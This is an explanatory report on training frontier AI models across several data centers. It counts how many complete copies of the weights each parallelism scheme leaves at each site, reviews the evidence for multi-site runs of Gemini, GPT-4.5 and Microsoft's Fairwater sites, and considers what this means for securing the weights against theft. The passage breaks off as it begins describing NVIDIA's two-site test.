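# Training frontier AI models across several data centers: where copies of the weights end up, and what that means for security

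## What counts as a copy of a model's weights?

Training the largest AI models takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Developers used to keep all the chips for one training run in a single data center, but they now train some of their largest models across several. The main product of training is a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model. Several proposals for protecting the most capable models therefore rely on keeping the weights at a few heavily guarded sites. A site here means one data center campus with its own perimeter, staff and power supply. Whether training across sites is compatible with these proposals depends on which sites end up with a copy of the weights, which in turn depends on what counts as a copy.

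A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Most of the operations are multiplications by large tables of numbers. Engineers choose the sequence of operations and the shape of the tables, which together make up the model's architecture. Training sets the numbers in the tables, which are called the weights.

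The example throughout is a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights. This size is realistic. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs of an internal NVIDIA model with 2 trillion weights, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the example model takes up 4 terabytes (TB). Engineers can round the weights to fewer bits for everyday use, usually with a small loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 1 TB.

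### What a thief gains, and still needs

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND singled out the weights as the asset most in need of protection because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. A thief who copies them doesn't need the chips, training data and accumulated engineering tricks required to reproduce them. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Most other things worth stealing from an AI developer are less useful by themselves. An architecture without weights can't be used until somebody pays to train it, and much training data is available from public sources or commercial sellers.

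Research know-how is the main exception. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a stolen training method can in some respects be worth more than any single model, because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models. But the thief needs compute, data and engineers to exploit the method, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately and trained further for other purposes. The weights may also reveal some of the know-how that went into them.

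According to RAND, a thief with the weights still needs the model's architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture contains far less information than the weights, many more employees have to know it, and an expert might infer it from the structure of the weights. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, gives instructions in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* for running that model on eight chips, with its 1.6 trillion weights stored as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Training NVIDIA's 2-trillion-weight model used as many as 12,288 chips.

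This applies only to models whose weights the developer keeps private. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as DeepSeek did, guarding particular copies is pointless.

### Training on many chips

Training starts from more or less random weights and improves them in small steps. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard outline of a step. In the forward pass, the chips run the model on a batch of training text and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the text. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each weight's effect on the loss. Software called the optimizer then uses the gradient to shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the updated weights.

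A training run takes many of these steps. Fan and colleagues used 158,900 steps, with batches of roughly 6.3 million tokens, to train a fairly small model on about a trillion tokens. A single chip would take far too long to train a large model. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model for about 54 days on some 16,000 chips, which would be more than 2,300 years of work for one chip.

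Memory is the other constraint. The NVIDIA chips that Fan and colleagues used hold about 298 gigabytes each, so the example model's 16-bit weights would fill 14 of them, leaving no memory for computation. Engineers therefore split the weights into pieces. A shard is the part of the weights, or of the other data that training needs, that one chip or storage device holds. A chip also uses weights from outside its own shard. In one common arrangement, it collects the missing pieces of a table from other chips just before a multiplication, uses the whole table, and then discards those pieces.

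A complete copy means all of a model's weights within one site, whether in one storage system or in shards spread across hundreds of chips. If a developer kept half of the model's layers at one site and the other half at another, neither site would have a complete copy.

Developers rarely use just one set of shards, because they want to process more text at once by adding replicas. A replica is a group of chips that together hold a complete copy of the weights and process their own share of the training data. In the usual form of training, all replicas start a step with identical weights, compute gradients on different text, combine those gradients, and make the same update. Each added replica speeds up the run and adds one more complete copy.

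The NVIDIA runs show how quickly copies accumulate. The 2-trillion-weight model is a mixture of experts, so many of its layers contain alternative sub-networks, called experts (512 per layer here), and send each token through only a few of them. Fan and colleagues spread the experts over 64 chips and then divided each expert's weights among 8 such groups, so one full set of experts occupied 512 chips. The run's 12,288 chips therefore held 24 complete copies of the model. The parts that every token passes through were repeated on every 64 chips, which makes 192 copies of those parts, including the ones in the 24 complete copies. These counts cover only the weights held on the chips during training, not any copies saved to disk.

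### Training state and checkpoints

The weights are only a fraction of what a training run has to keep. The most common optimizers, the Adam family, also keep a running average of each weight's past gradients and a running average of their squares, and use both to decide how far to move the weight. Chips compute faster with 16-bit numbers, but many updates are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. The optimizer therefore keeps a second, 32-bit version of every weight, called the master copy. At each step, it updates the master copy and then produces new 16-bit weights from it.

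The training state is the weights plus these extra numbers, which together are all the per-weight data a run needs to resume exactly where it stopped. Han and colleagues put it at 14 bytes per weight, which gives the following sizes for the example model.

| Part of the training state | Bytes per weight | Size for 2 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 4 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 8 TB |
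| Running average of gradients | 4 | 8 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 28 TB |

Other sources support this ratio. *FastPersist* (2024) also gives about 14 bytes per weight, and *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that a saved training state is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Higher figures usually include data that a run does not have to save. For instance, *ZeRO* (2019) gives 16 bytes because it includes 2 bytes for the current gradient, which the chips compute anew at every step. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses "training state" even more broadly, to include both the gradients and the intermediate results of the forward pass.

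The 28 TB figure depends on the optimizer. For their largest runs, Fan and colleagues used a newer optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. By the same arithmetic, a model trained entirely with Muon would need about 10 bytes per weight, or 20 TB in the example. The usual reference point is still 14 bytes per weight.

Each replica has a full copy of the weights, but not necessarily of the training state. In NVIDIA's software, each replica holds all the 16-bit weights, but the replicas split the optimizer state among themselves, so the whole run holds only one copy of it. The chips in one replica can therefore hold everything a thief would want but lack most of what the developer would need to restart the run.

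Training runs restart often because chips fail, and in most training systems one failure stops the whole job. Han and colleagues cite 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training, more than eight a day, of which 419 were unexpected. To avoid losing weeks of work, developers save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the training state, or of the weights alone. A checkpoint for restarting has to include the optimizer's numbers, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) stresses, and takes up 28 TB in the example. A checkpoint for testing the partly trained model needs only the 4 TB of weights.

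A checkpoint is usually saved as a large number of files, possibly on many storage devices, because each chip writes its own shard. Splitting the weights this way gives only limited protection against theft. In NVIDIA's system, every shard is saved with a label giving its position in the full table, so that engineers can reload the checkpoint on a different number of chips. These labels would also help a thief put the shards together, and they reveal the dimensions of the tables, which are part of the model's architecture.

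A thief who only wants to use the model also needs much less than the full 28 TB. They can drop the optimizer's running averages and one of the two versions of the weights, which leaves 4 TB, or about 1 TB if each weight is rounded to 4 bits. Four of the NVIDIA chips would have just enough memory to hold the 1 TB version, and eight could hold it with room left to run the model.

### Copies, sites and readers

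"How many copies of the weights are there?" can refer to the total number of complete copies on chips and in storage, the number of sites that hold at least one complete copy, or the number of people and programs that can read one. These numbers can change independently, and people arguing about distributed training often switch from one to another.

If all 12,288 chips in the NVIDIA example were on one campus, that site would hold 24 complete copies of the weights, not counting saved checkpoints. If the developer shrank the run to 512 chips, there would be one copy, still at one site. If the developer instead kept the full run and sent a single snapshot of the weights to a backup store on another campus, the number of copies would rise from 24 to 25 and the number of sites from one to two. If fifty researchers were then given permission to open the backup, fifty more people could read the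 weights, but the number of copies and sites would stay the same.

The total number of copies is the least useful of these numbers for judging security. A thief needs only one copy, and 24 replicas in the same hall share a fence, a network and a staff. Each additional replica does give an intruder a few more machines to try. A new site, however, adds another fence, staff, set of suppliers and outside connection, any of which may be weaker than its counterpart at the first site. RAND makes the general point that good security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists.

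The number of people and programs that can read the weights matters because many thefts begin with one that has legitimate access. The training software has to read the weights, as do programs that test the model or use it to answer requests, and people may be able to read them too. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI developers, said in a talk, *Security*, that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centers. Experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some said weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

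An encrypted checkpoint still counts as a copy at the site that stores it, but a technician who steals the disks without the key cannot read it. Weights are harder to protect this way on the chips in a training run, because the chips have to work on decrypted numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes "weight enclaves", closed-off parts of a developer's network that contain every system with direct access to the weights and run only approved code. The draft requires each enclave to lie within a single facility, which restricts both where the weights are held and what can read them. Security plans generally concentrate on the number of sites that hold the weights and the number of people and systems that can read them. They limit the total number of copies mainly because stray copies are hard to track.

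The usual scale for such protection is RAND's five security levels, which rank a system by the attackers it can probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 is enough against professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically. SL3 covers organized cybercrime and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should defeat most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should defeat most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 attacker to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and the task force behind the draft standard wants to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. A hardened site is one built and staffed to roughly SL4 or SL5.

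## Which frontier models have been trained across several data centers?

Google has documented training at least two models across several data centers, Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster of chips, but it has not said that the clusters were at different sites. Neither company has published the locations. Microsoft has built a network for training a single model in Wisconsin and Atlanta at once, but it has not named any model trained across both sites in its announcements.

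The evidence for these cases is uneven. The best evidence is a developer's own statement about a finished model, though this is often one sentence in a long technical report. Outside analysts infer some of what developers leave out from chip counts, power use and satellite images. A company's announcement that its network can support training across sites shows only that the company could train a model this way.

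### Buildings, campuses and regions

"Multiple data centers" can mean buildings next to each other or campuses in different states. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines distributed training as training on "physically distant pools of compute" under one coordinator, but sets no minimum distance. Press coverage can be looser still. The technology news site GeekWire described Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana as "a similar approach" to Microsoft's network, which links data centers roughly 700 miles apart, although Rainier is a single complex of seven buildings on a little over 1,200 acres.

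A model trained in all seven buildings would therefore still be at one site. Even a single "data center" may be several buildings. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes the Wisconsin facility as three buildings on 315 acres.

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) identifies two main Google regions, meaning groups of campuses in the same part of the country. The first, on the border of Iowa and Nebraska, has three campuses about 15 miles from each other and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. The second has three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. A training run that used the whole Iowa–Nebraska region would put weights at four separately fenced sites, all within about an hour's drive of each other. A run that used both regions would also send traffic over hundreds of miles of fiber.

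### Google's Gemini models

Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, is the earliest well-documented case. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) reports that it was trained on a large fleet of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, "across multiple datacenters". The chips came in pods of 4,096, with very fast connections inside each pod. Google split the model's computations among the chips within a pod and used data parallelism between pods, so that different pods processed different training text. Training was synchronous, as is usual, meaning that all copies of the model made each update together. One program directed the entire run, and the team judged Google's existing network between clusters fast enough for synchronous training.

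Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Ultra across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but declined to say how many. Google's previous flagship, PaLM-2, had used a single facility. Kurian said a larger cluster needs more space and power, and that if one location had a power problem, Google would have others. The point about power problems makes little sense for buildings on the same power supply, so Ultra probably ran on more than one campus, unless Kurian was using "sites" loosely. The distance between the sites remains unknown. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* still described both the number of sites and their spacing as unclear.

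Kryś and colleagues also list Gemini 1.5 as a model trained across several data centers, citing Google's report on it. They note that the exact distances aren't public.

For Gemini 2.5, Google used a newer chip and larger pods. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training over multiple pods of 8,960 chips each, again "distributed across multiple datacenters". Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. A new recovery system let training resume within tens of seconds, instead of waiting for healthy machines, which could have taken ten minutes or more each time. The run then continued on fewer chips, at about 97% of full speed, while the failed part recovered.

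The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. The team attributed the rest to reconfiguring after failures and to rare cases when the recovery system didn't work, and listed no time lost to the links between data centers. The 93.4% could include short waits within each step, but splitting the run evidently didn't slow Google's training much.

Sources disagree about how far apart those data centers were. The research group Epoch AI states in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that Google split the run across "multiple, nearby datacenter buildings", but a footnote shows that this is an inference. Epoch AI started from an estimate that the run took between 5×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Assuming that the run lasted 100 days and the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed, it concluded that Google needed between 2 and 20 pods, which would draw roughly 20 to 200 megawatts,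 with a central estimate of 40. It suspected that Google used two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on its campus in New Albany, near Columbus.

The power estimate shows that one campus could have held the run. Patel and colleagues estimate that the western part of Google's Council Bluffs campus alone had close to 300 megawatts of computing equipment in 2024. But Google was using much of that capacity for other work, and Kurian's argument about resilience gave it a reason to split even a run that would have fit on one campus. The power estimate is therefore only weak evidence of where the run took place.

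A more recent Google paper offers evidence against Epoch AI's guess. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) first repeat that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on pods "in multiple data centers". In their conclusion, they credit the TPU design with allowing training "across multiple supercomputers in multiple regions", and cite the Gemini 2.5 report. If they mean regions as far apart as Iowa and Ohio, the run spanned hundreds of miles and the guess is wrong.

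As Google engineers, they are in a position to know, but they don't define "region" or give distances, and the report they cite refers only to data centers. They may have been adding a detail that the Gemini Team left out, or paraphrasing carelessly. There is firm evidence that Gemini 2.5 was trained in several data centers and suggestive evidence that it was trained on several campuses, but not enough to establish that Google trained it across distant regions.

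The newest model that Jouppi and colleagues discuss is Gemini 2.5, so their paper doesn't show how Google trained Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. Google's hardware plans suggest that it expects to keep combining sites. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) announced a network that can connect 134,000 TPUs in a single data center and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. A million chips would fill at least eight data centers of that size. But Vahdat and Lohmeyer were presenting products for cloud customers and didn't name any model trained this way. Google researchers have also said they are "exploring" training across more locations with methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which the newsletter Data Center Richness covered.

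The design of Google's network may matter for the security of such runs. Google Cloud describes separate networks for traffic within a pod and between pods. It extends jobs across sites over a third network, Jupiter, which also connects the chips to storage and general-purpose computers. Microsoft, by contrast, has built a network specifically for AI traffic between sites.

### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

The main evidence that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was trained across several data centers is a remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect. In a recorded discussion of the model's training, he said that OpenAI needed more compute than it could get in one cluster, and so "had to go to multicluster training". *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes on the model, quotes the remark. Tootoonchian added that OpenAI could not have trained the model on exactly the software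 it had used for GPT-4.

A cluster is a group of chips on a shared fast network. One site can contain several clusters, which is how Kurian described Gemini Ultra's sites. Training on several clusters can therefore take place on one campus, or even in one building. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* credits "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural, without giving their locations.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless use GPT-4.5 as their main example of a model trained at many locations under central control. They cite only OpenAI for this, so their classification adds no independent evidence about where the clusters were.

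Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the data centers used to train GPT-4.5 were close together. In September 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, Microsoft's largest training cluster was on an Arizona campus where the company planned more data centers. OpenAI could have trained across several clusters on that campus. More than a year later, in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across multiple regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. He was promoting a new product, and he may not have known how Google trained its models. But he would have been well placed to know if OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across distant parts of Microsoft's cloud.

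Dylan Patel told Transformer that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have worked out how to train across data centers, and pointed to Microsoft's contracts with fiber companies, worth more than $10 billion. Those contracts are good evidence that Microsoft intended to connect its data centers, but they don't show that OpenAI used the connections to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI has confirmed only that it used several clusters, which may have been on one campus.

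### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers for training and running AI models. The one in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. The following month, Microsoft announced that it had connected Atlanta to its first Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and called the result an "AI superfactory". The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire.

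The Wisconsin data center wasn't finished at the time of the announcement. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, from September 2025, described construction as in its final phases, with an opening planned for early 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported that it had brought equipment online there in April and that the facility was fully operational by June 23. A training run that used both new data centers therefore can't have started before April 2026. Atlanta may have worked with other sites earlier, since Microsoft's *Infinite scale* also describes connections from Atlanta to the company's older AI supercomputers.

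Each Fairwater data center runs as one cluster, which Microsoft designed to hold hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips. Data travels between sites over a network Microsoft calls its AI WAN (wide area network), made of optical fiber reserved for AI work. The network combines new fiber with fiber the company had bought years earlier for other purposes. Microsoft put the total at 120,000 miles. It said it built so far from Wisconsin because of the availability of land and power.

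The intended use Russinovich describes matches ordinary synchronous training. Microsoft says the sites can cooperate this way in "nearly real-time". If Microsoft uses the network as he described, chips in both Wisconsin and Georgia will take part in every update of the weights.

Microsoft's executives have described separate networks for connecting data centers within a region and between regions. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Microsoft's chief executive and toured the Atlanta data center, Fairwater 2. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told him that Fairwater 4, then under construction nearby, would share a one-petabit network with it. The AI WAN would connect both to Wisconsin, where Microsoft was building several more Fairwaters. Nadella said that a single training job could run across all of these sites. He also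 expected to use the same chips to generate training data and serve customers, so the sites may not always be training one model together, even if they are permanently connected.

The number of Fairwaters is therefore a poor guide to the number of sites. Microsoft is building a second facility next to the first in Mount Pleasant, due to be completed in 2028, and expects the full-time workforce there to grow from nearly 550 to around 800. If the two facilities share a perimeter and staff, they will form one larger site. Fairwater 4 could also be part of the Atlanta site or a separate one, since Guthrie said only that it was nearby.

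Microsoft has named OpenAI, its own superintelligence team and its Copilot products as users of the combined system. It didn't name a model trained across Wisconsin and Atlanta when it announced the connection, or when it declared the Wisconsin facility fully operational. Developers may have had little need for such a run so far. Guthrie told Patel that the Atlanta data center offered about ten times the compute used to train GPT-5, so a developer could train a much larger model there without using Wisconsin.

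Distance itself is probably not the obstacle. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested data-parallel training of a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers (about 620 miles) apart. The Fairwater sites are about that far apart, but NVIDIA's model was only about a sixth the size of the 2-trillion-weight example.

### Other developers

For Anthropic, the evidence is older and less specific. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to extend the training of large models from one site to several campuses, but they named no Anthropic model or location. Amazon's Project Rainier shows that a company can build a very large training complex at a single site. Kryś and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models already trained in several data centers, but none from Anthropic, Meta or a Chinese developer.

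They classed Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as trained at a single location. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which still builds very large individual sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center in the world. The same group estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Chinese developers who want to match the largest American runs may have a stronger reason to combine sites, but that doesn't show that they have done so.

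The training runs that span the longest distances on record are for much smaller models. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training, because outside contributors supply the chips, and distinguish it from a company spreading a run over its own data centers. These projects generally aim to produce open models, so they have no secret weights to protect.

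The table grades the main cases by the best evidence for each.

| Developer | Model or site | Distance | Source | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra | Undisclosed | *Gemini*; DCD | Documented by the developer, including "multiple sites" |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | Undisclosed | Kryś and colleagues | Reported by others, citing Google |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed; nearby buildings or separate regions | *Gemini 2.5*; Epoch AI; Jouppi and colleagues | Several data centers documented by the developer; distance disputed |
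| Google | Clusters of over a million TPUs | Unspecified | Vahdat and Lohmeyer | Announced as a capability |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | *GPT 4.5*; Kryś and colleagues | Several clusters confirmed by the developer; several data centers reported by others |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta | About 700 miles | Microsoft; GeekWire | Announced as a capability; no model named |
| NVIDIA | Test with a 340-billion-weight model | About 620 miles | Epoch AI | Reported by others |
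| Anthropic | No model named | Unspecified | Patel and colleagues | Plans reported by others |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Single location | Kryś and colleagues | Reported by others |

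## How many copies does synchronous training across sites create?

Synchronous training gives every participating site access to at least one complete copy of the weights. The total number of copies depends on how many chips the developer uses and how many make up a replica, so training across sites doesn't necessarily increase it. Spreading the same chips over three sites instead of one leaves the total unchanged but triples the number of places where a thief could find a copy. Engineers can greatly reduce the number of stored copies, but the chips at each site still need all of the weights in every training step.

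### One step of a run

For Gemini Ultra, Google split the model among the chips inside each pod and gave different pods different training text. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, describes this as the typical way to train on more than one pod. Chips that share a layer have to exchange intermediate results many times during a step, so they need the fast connections inside a pod. Replicas of the model only have to combine their gradients once per step, so they can use the slower network between pods. For the type of chip that trained Gemini 2.5, that network gives each chip less than a tenth of the speed of a single link inside the pod, measured in one direction. The algorithm is the same whether the pods are in the same hall or in different states.

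Suppose three sites of equal size train one model this way. At the start of a step, all three have the same weights. The chips at each site run the model on a third of the batch and compute a gradient from that text alone. The sites then average their three gradients over the inter-site link, and the optimizer at each site uses the average to update the weights. In its simplest form, the update is

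wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gradients from the three sites, and η is the learning rate, a small number that controls how far the weights move. Adam replaces the average gradient with a quantity it calculates from that average and its own running averages, but these are also the same at every site. If the sites differ in size, the larger ones process more text and their gradients count for more in the average.

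A single weight might start at 0.500, with a learning rate of 0.01. If the three sites compute gradients of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for it, the average is 0.2 and all three sites change the weight to 0.498. If each site had used only its own gradient, the weights would have become 0.498, 0.495 and 0.501, and after thousands of steps the sites would have three different models. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that the purpose of the exchange is to keep the replicas from drifting apart.

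The formula also shows why every site needs the current weights. Each gradient describes how the loss would change if the weights moved slightly away from wₜ, and computing it requires running the model with wₜ. A site with last week's weights would compute the gradient of last week's model, and a site with only half of the layers couldn't turn text into a prediction unless another site ran the rest. The requirement also applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each token passes through only a few experts, but a batch of millions of tokens will normally use nearly all of them.

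In normal operation, the weights don't have to cross the inter-site link. Each site can start from the same initial weights and compute every later version from the averaged gradients. But a site that joins late, or loses its chips' memory in a failure, needs a fresh copy. *Gemini* reports that Google kept redundant copies of the model's state in the chips' memory and used an intact replica to restore a failed one, because reloading checkpoints from storage would have been too slow. With this method, the largest job spent 97% of its time on useful new steps, up from 85%. Extra replicas therefore make a run more reliable as well as faster. If the only intact replicas are at another site, the weights have to cross the link to restore the failed one.

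### Counting copies on 90,000 chips

Suppose one replica of the 2-trillion-weight example fills 1,000 chips, about twice as many as NVIDIA used to hold a full set of experts in its run of that size. A developer with 90,000 chips at one site would have 90 replicas, and so 90 complete copies of the weights. If the developer spread the chips evenly over three sites, each site would have 30 copies. The total would still be 90, but three sites would have complete copies instead of one.

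Dividing the chips unevenly doesn't change how many sites hold a complete copy of the weights. With 60,000 chips at the first site, 29,000 at the second and 1,000 at the third, the sites would have 60, 29 and one copies respectively. The third site would contribute only about 1% of the computing, but its copy would be as complete and current as any other. A developer therefore can't limit the weights' exposure by giving a poorly protected site a small share of the work.

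The comparison holds the number of chips fixed, which simplifies the arithmetic but is a little artificial, because developers mostly use several sites when they can't get enough power or space at one. If the developer in the example added a fourth site with 30,000 more chips, the total would rise to 120 copies across four sites. The extra 30 copies would come from the larger run, and the developer would also have them if the first site had room for all the chips.

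### Storing fewer copies

Ninety copies of the same numbers take up a lot of memory. *ZeRO* introduced the standard method for removing this duplication, which has three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimizer's numbers among the chips that would otherwise each hold all of them. Stage 2 divides the gradients too, and stage 3, or ZeRO-3, also divides the weights that the chips use for computation. ZeRO-3 is also called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), after the version in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

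Under ZeRO-3, each chip collects the missing shards of a layer just before using it and discards them afterwards. It does this in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, when the chips also combine their gradients. Each chip ends up with the combined gradient for its own shard and updates only that shard. According to *ZeRO*, this takes about 1.5 times as much communication as ordinary data parallelism.

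If the developer in the example applied ZeRO-3 separately at each of the three sites, the 30,000 chips at a site would together store one complete copy instead of 30. The weights would take up 4 TB per site instead of 120 TB, or about 0.13 GB per chip instead of 4 GB. The total would fall from 90 copies to three, but every site would still have a complete copy.

The developer could go further and shard a single copy of the weights across all 90,000 chips. Each site would then store only a third of the weights, about 1.3 TB, and no site would have a complete copy between steps. This seems to let the developer train at three sites without trusting any of them with the whole model.

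Meta has used this arrangement between buildings, but to save memory rather than for security. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that the company has trained on more than 100,000 chips across several data center buildings since Llama 4. They don't say whether those buildings shared a campus. Meta used FSDP as the outermost split, so chips in different buildings sent one another weights as well as gradients. It arranged the layers so that this traffic could overlap with computation, and only 11.3% of all network traffic crossed between buildings.

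The security benefit is small, because the chips at each site still collect every layer during each step. In the three-site example, each site would receive, use and discard the 2.7 TB it didn't store thousands of times over the run. An intruder who controlled the training software at one site could record the layers as they arrived and have all 4 TB after a single step. In the simplest version of FSDP, every chip assembles every layer, so one compromised chip would be enough. Large runs usually also divide each layer among several chips, so an intruder would need to control more of them, but those chips are typically close together at the same site.

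If a thief copies only what one site stores at one moment, sharding across sites limits the theft to a third of the weights plus whatever layers were in use. But sharding also sends weights over the inter-site link in every step, while ordinary data parallelism would send only gradients. Whether sharding is worthwhile depends on how well the developer can protect the link.

### Sharding within sites and replicating between them

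Developers also have engineering reasons not to shard over too many chips. *TorchTitan* (2024) explains that collecting a layer takes longer when more chips hold pieces of it. Beyond some point, the chips spend more time waiting for weights than computing with them, and adding more chips doesn't help.

The usual solution is hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP). *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes it as a grid of R groups with S chips each. The chips in a group divide one complete copy of the model among themselves and collect layers only from each other. Chips that hold the same shard in different groups then combine their gradients, so the R copies stay identical. The system therefore stores R copies, and the developer can choose R. With 90,000 chips, groups of 1,000 give 90 copies and groups of 30,000 give three.

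In practice, groups can be very small. Ai2's *OLMo-core Sharding and Parallelism*, the documentation for a nonprofit AI lab's training software, describes a default in which each group is one machine, with eight chips in its example. Collecting layers then uses only the fast connections inside the machine. A model that fits into such a group would have one complete copy per machine. Models as large as the 2-trillion-weight example need much larger groups, but the same reasoning suggests that a site with tens of thousands of chips will normally store several copies. The minimum with this method is one copy per site, but developers have a reason to store more because smaller groups can collect layers faster.

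Google's Gemma models are a small, well-documented example of sharding within pods and replicating between them. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that Google trained the 7-billion-weight version on 16 pods of 256 chips each. Each pod held 16 complete copies of the model, each split across 16 chips, so the whole run had 256 copies. For the 2-billion-weight version, each of the 512 chips held a complete copy.

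Those counts assume that Google further divided only the optimizer state among the replicas, as *Gemma* describes. But *Gemma* compares the technique to ZeRO-3, which also divides the weights. If Google divided the weights within each pod, the larger model had 16 stored copies instead of 256. Either way, each pod had at least one complete copy, so the number of sites with one would be the same. *Gemma* doesn't give the pods' locations, but if they were at four sites, all four had the complete model.

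Distance makes the hybrid form more attractive. Li and colleagues suggest placing the groups in different buildings, so that the heavy traffic from collecting layers stays inside each building and only gradients travel between them. They tested this with a 17-billion-weight model on a small cluster. When the connection between the two halves of the cluster was fairly good, the hybrid form was slightly slower than FSDP, because its higher memory use forced them to process text in smaller portions. When they cut the connection to a sixteenth of full capacity, the hybrid form was about 7% faster.

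Their simulations of longer distances support this. In one set, FSDP between buildings slowed down especially sharply once the delay on the link reached a millisecond, roughly the time a signal takes to travel 200 km through fiber, because the chips were passing many small pieces around a long chain and each piece had to wait for the link. So FSDP between sites, which would leave each site with only a fraction of the weights, works worst when the sites are far apart, and developers who care about speed will tend to store at least one complete copy at each site.

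The table compares the arrangements for the example.

| Arrangement of 90,000 chips | Complete copies stored | Weights stored at each site | Sites that use all the weights in every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, replicas of 1,000 chips | 90 | 90 copies | 1 |
| Three sites, replicas of 1,000 chips | 90 | 30 copies | 3 |
| Three sites, sharded within each site | 3 | 1 copy | 3 |
| Three sites, sharded across all of them | None at any single site | One-third of a copy | 3 |

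The optimizer's numbers can be divided differently from the weights. *SS-HSDP* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the hybrid form that gives each group its own 16-bit weights but divides the master copy and the running averages among all the groups. If each group filled a site, each site would have a usable model but not the complete training state. As the next test shows, developers may have good reasons to keep the full training state at every site instead.

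### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometers

NVIDIA has published the setup and results of its test with a 340-billion-weight model, Nemotron-4 340B. The company first trained the model on 3,072 chips at one data center in Chicago, then with half of the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from one site to the other and back.

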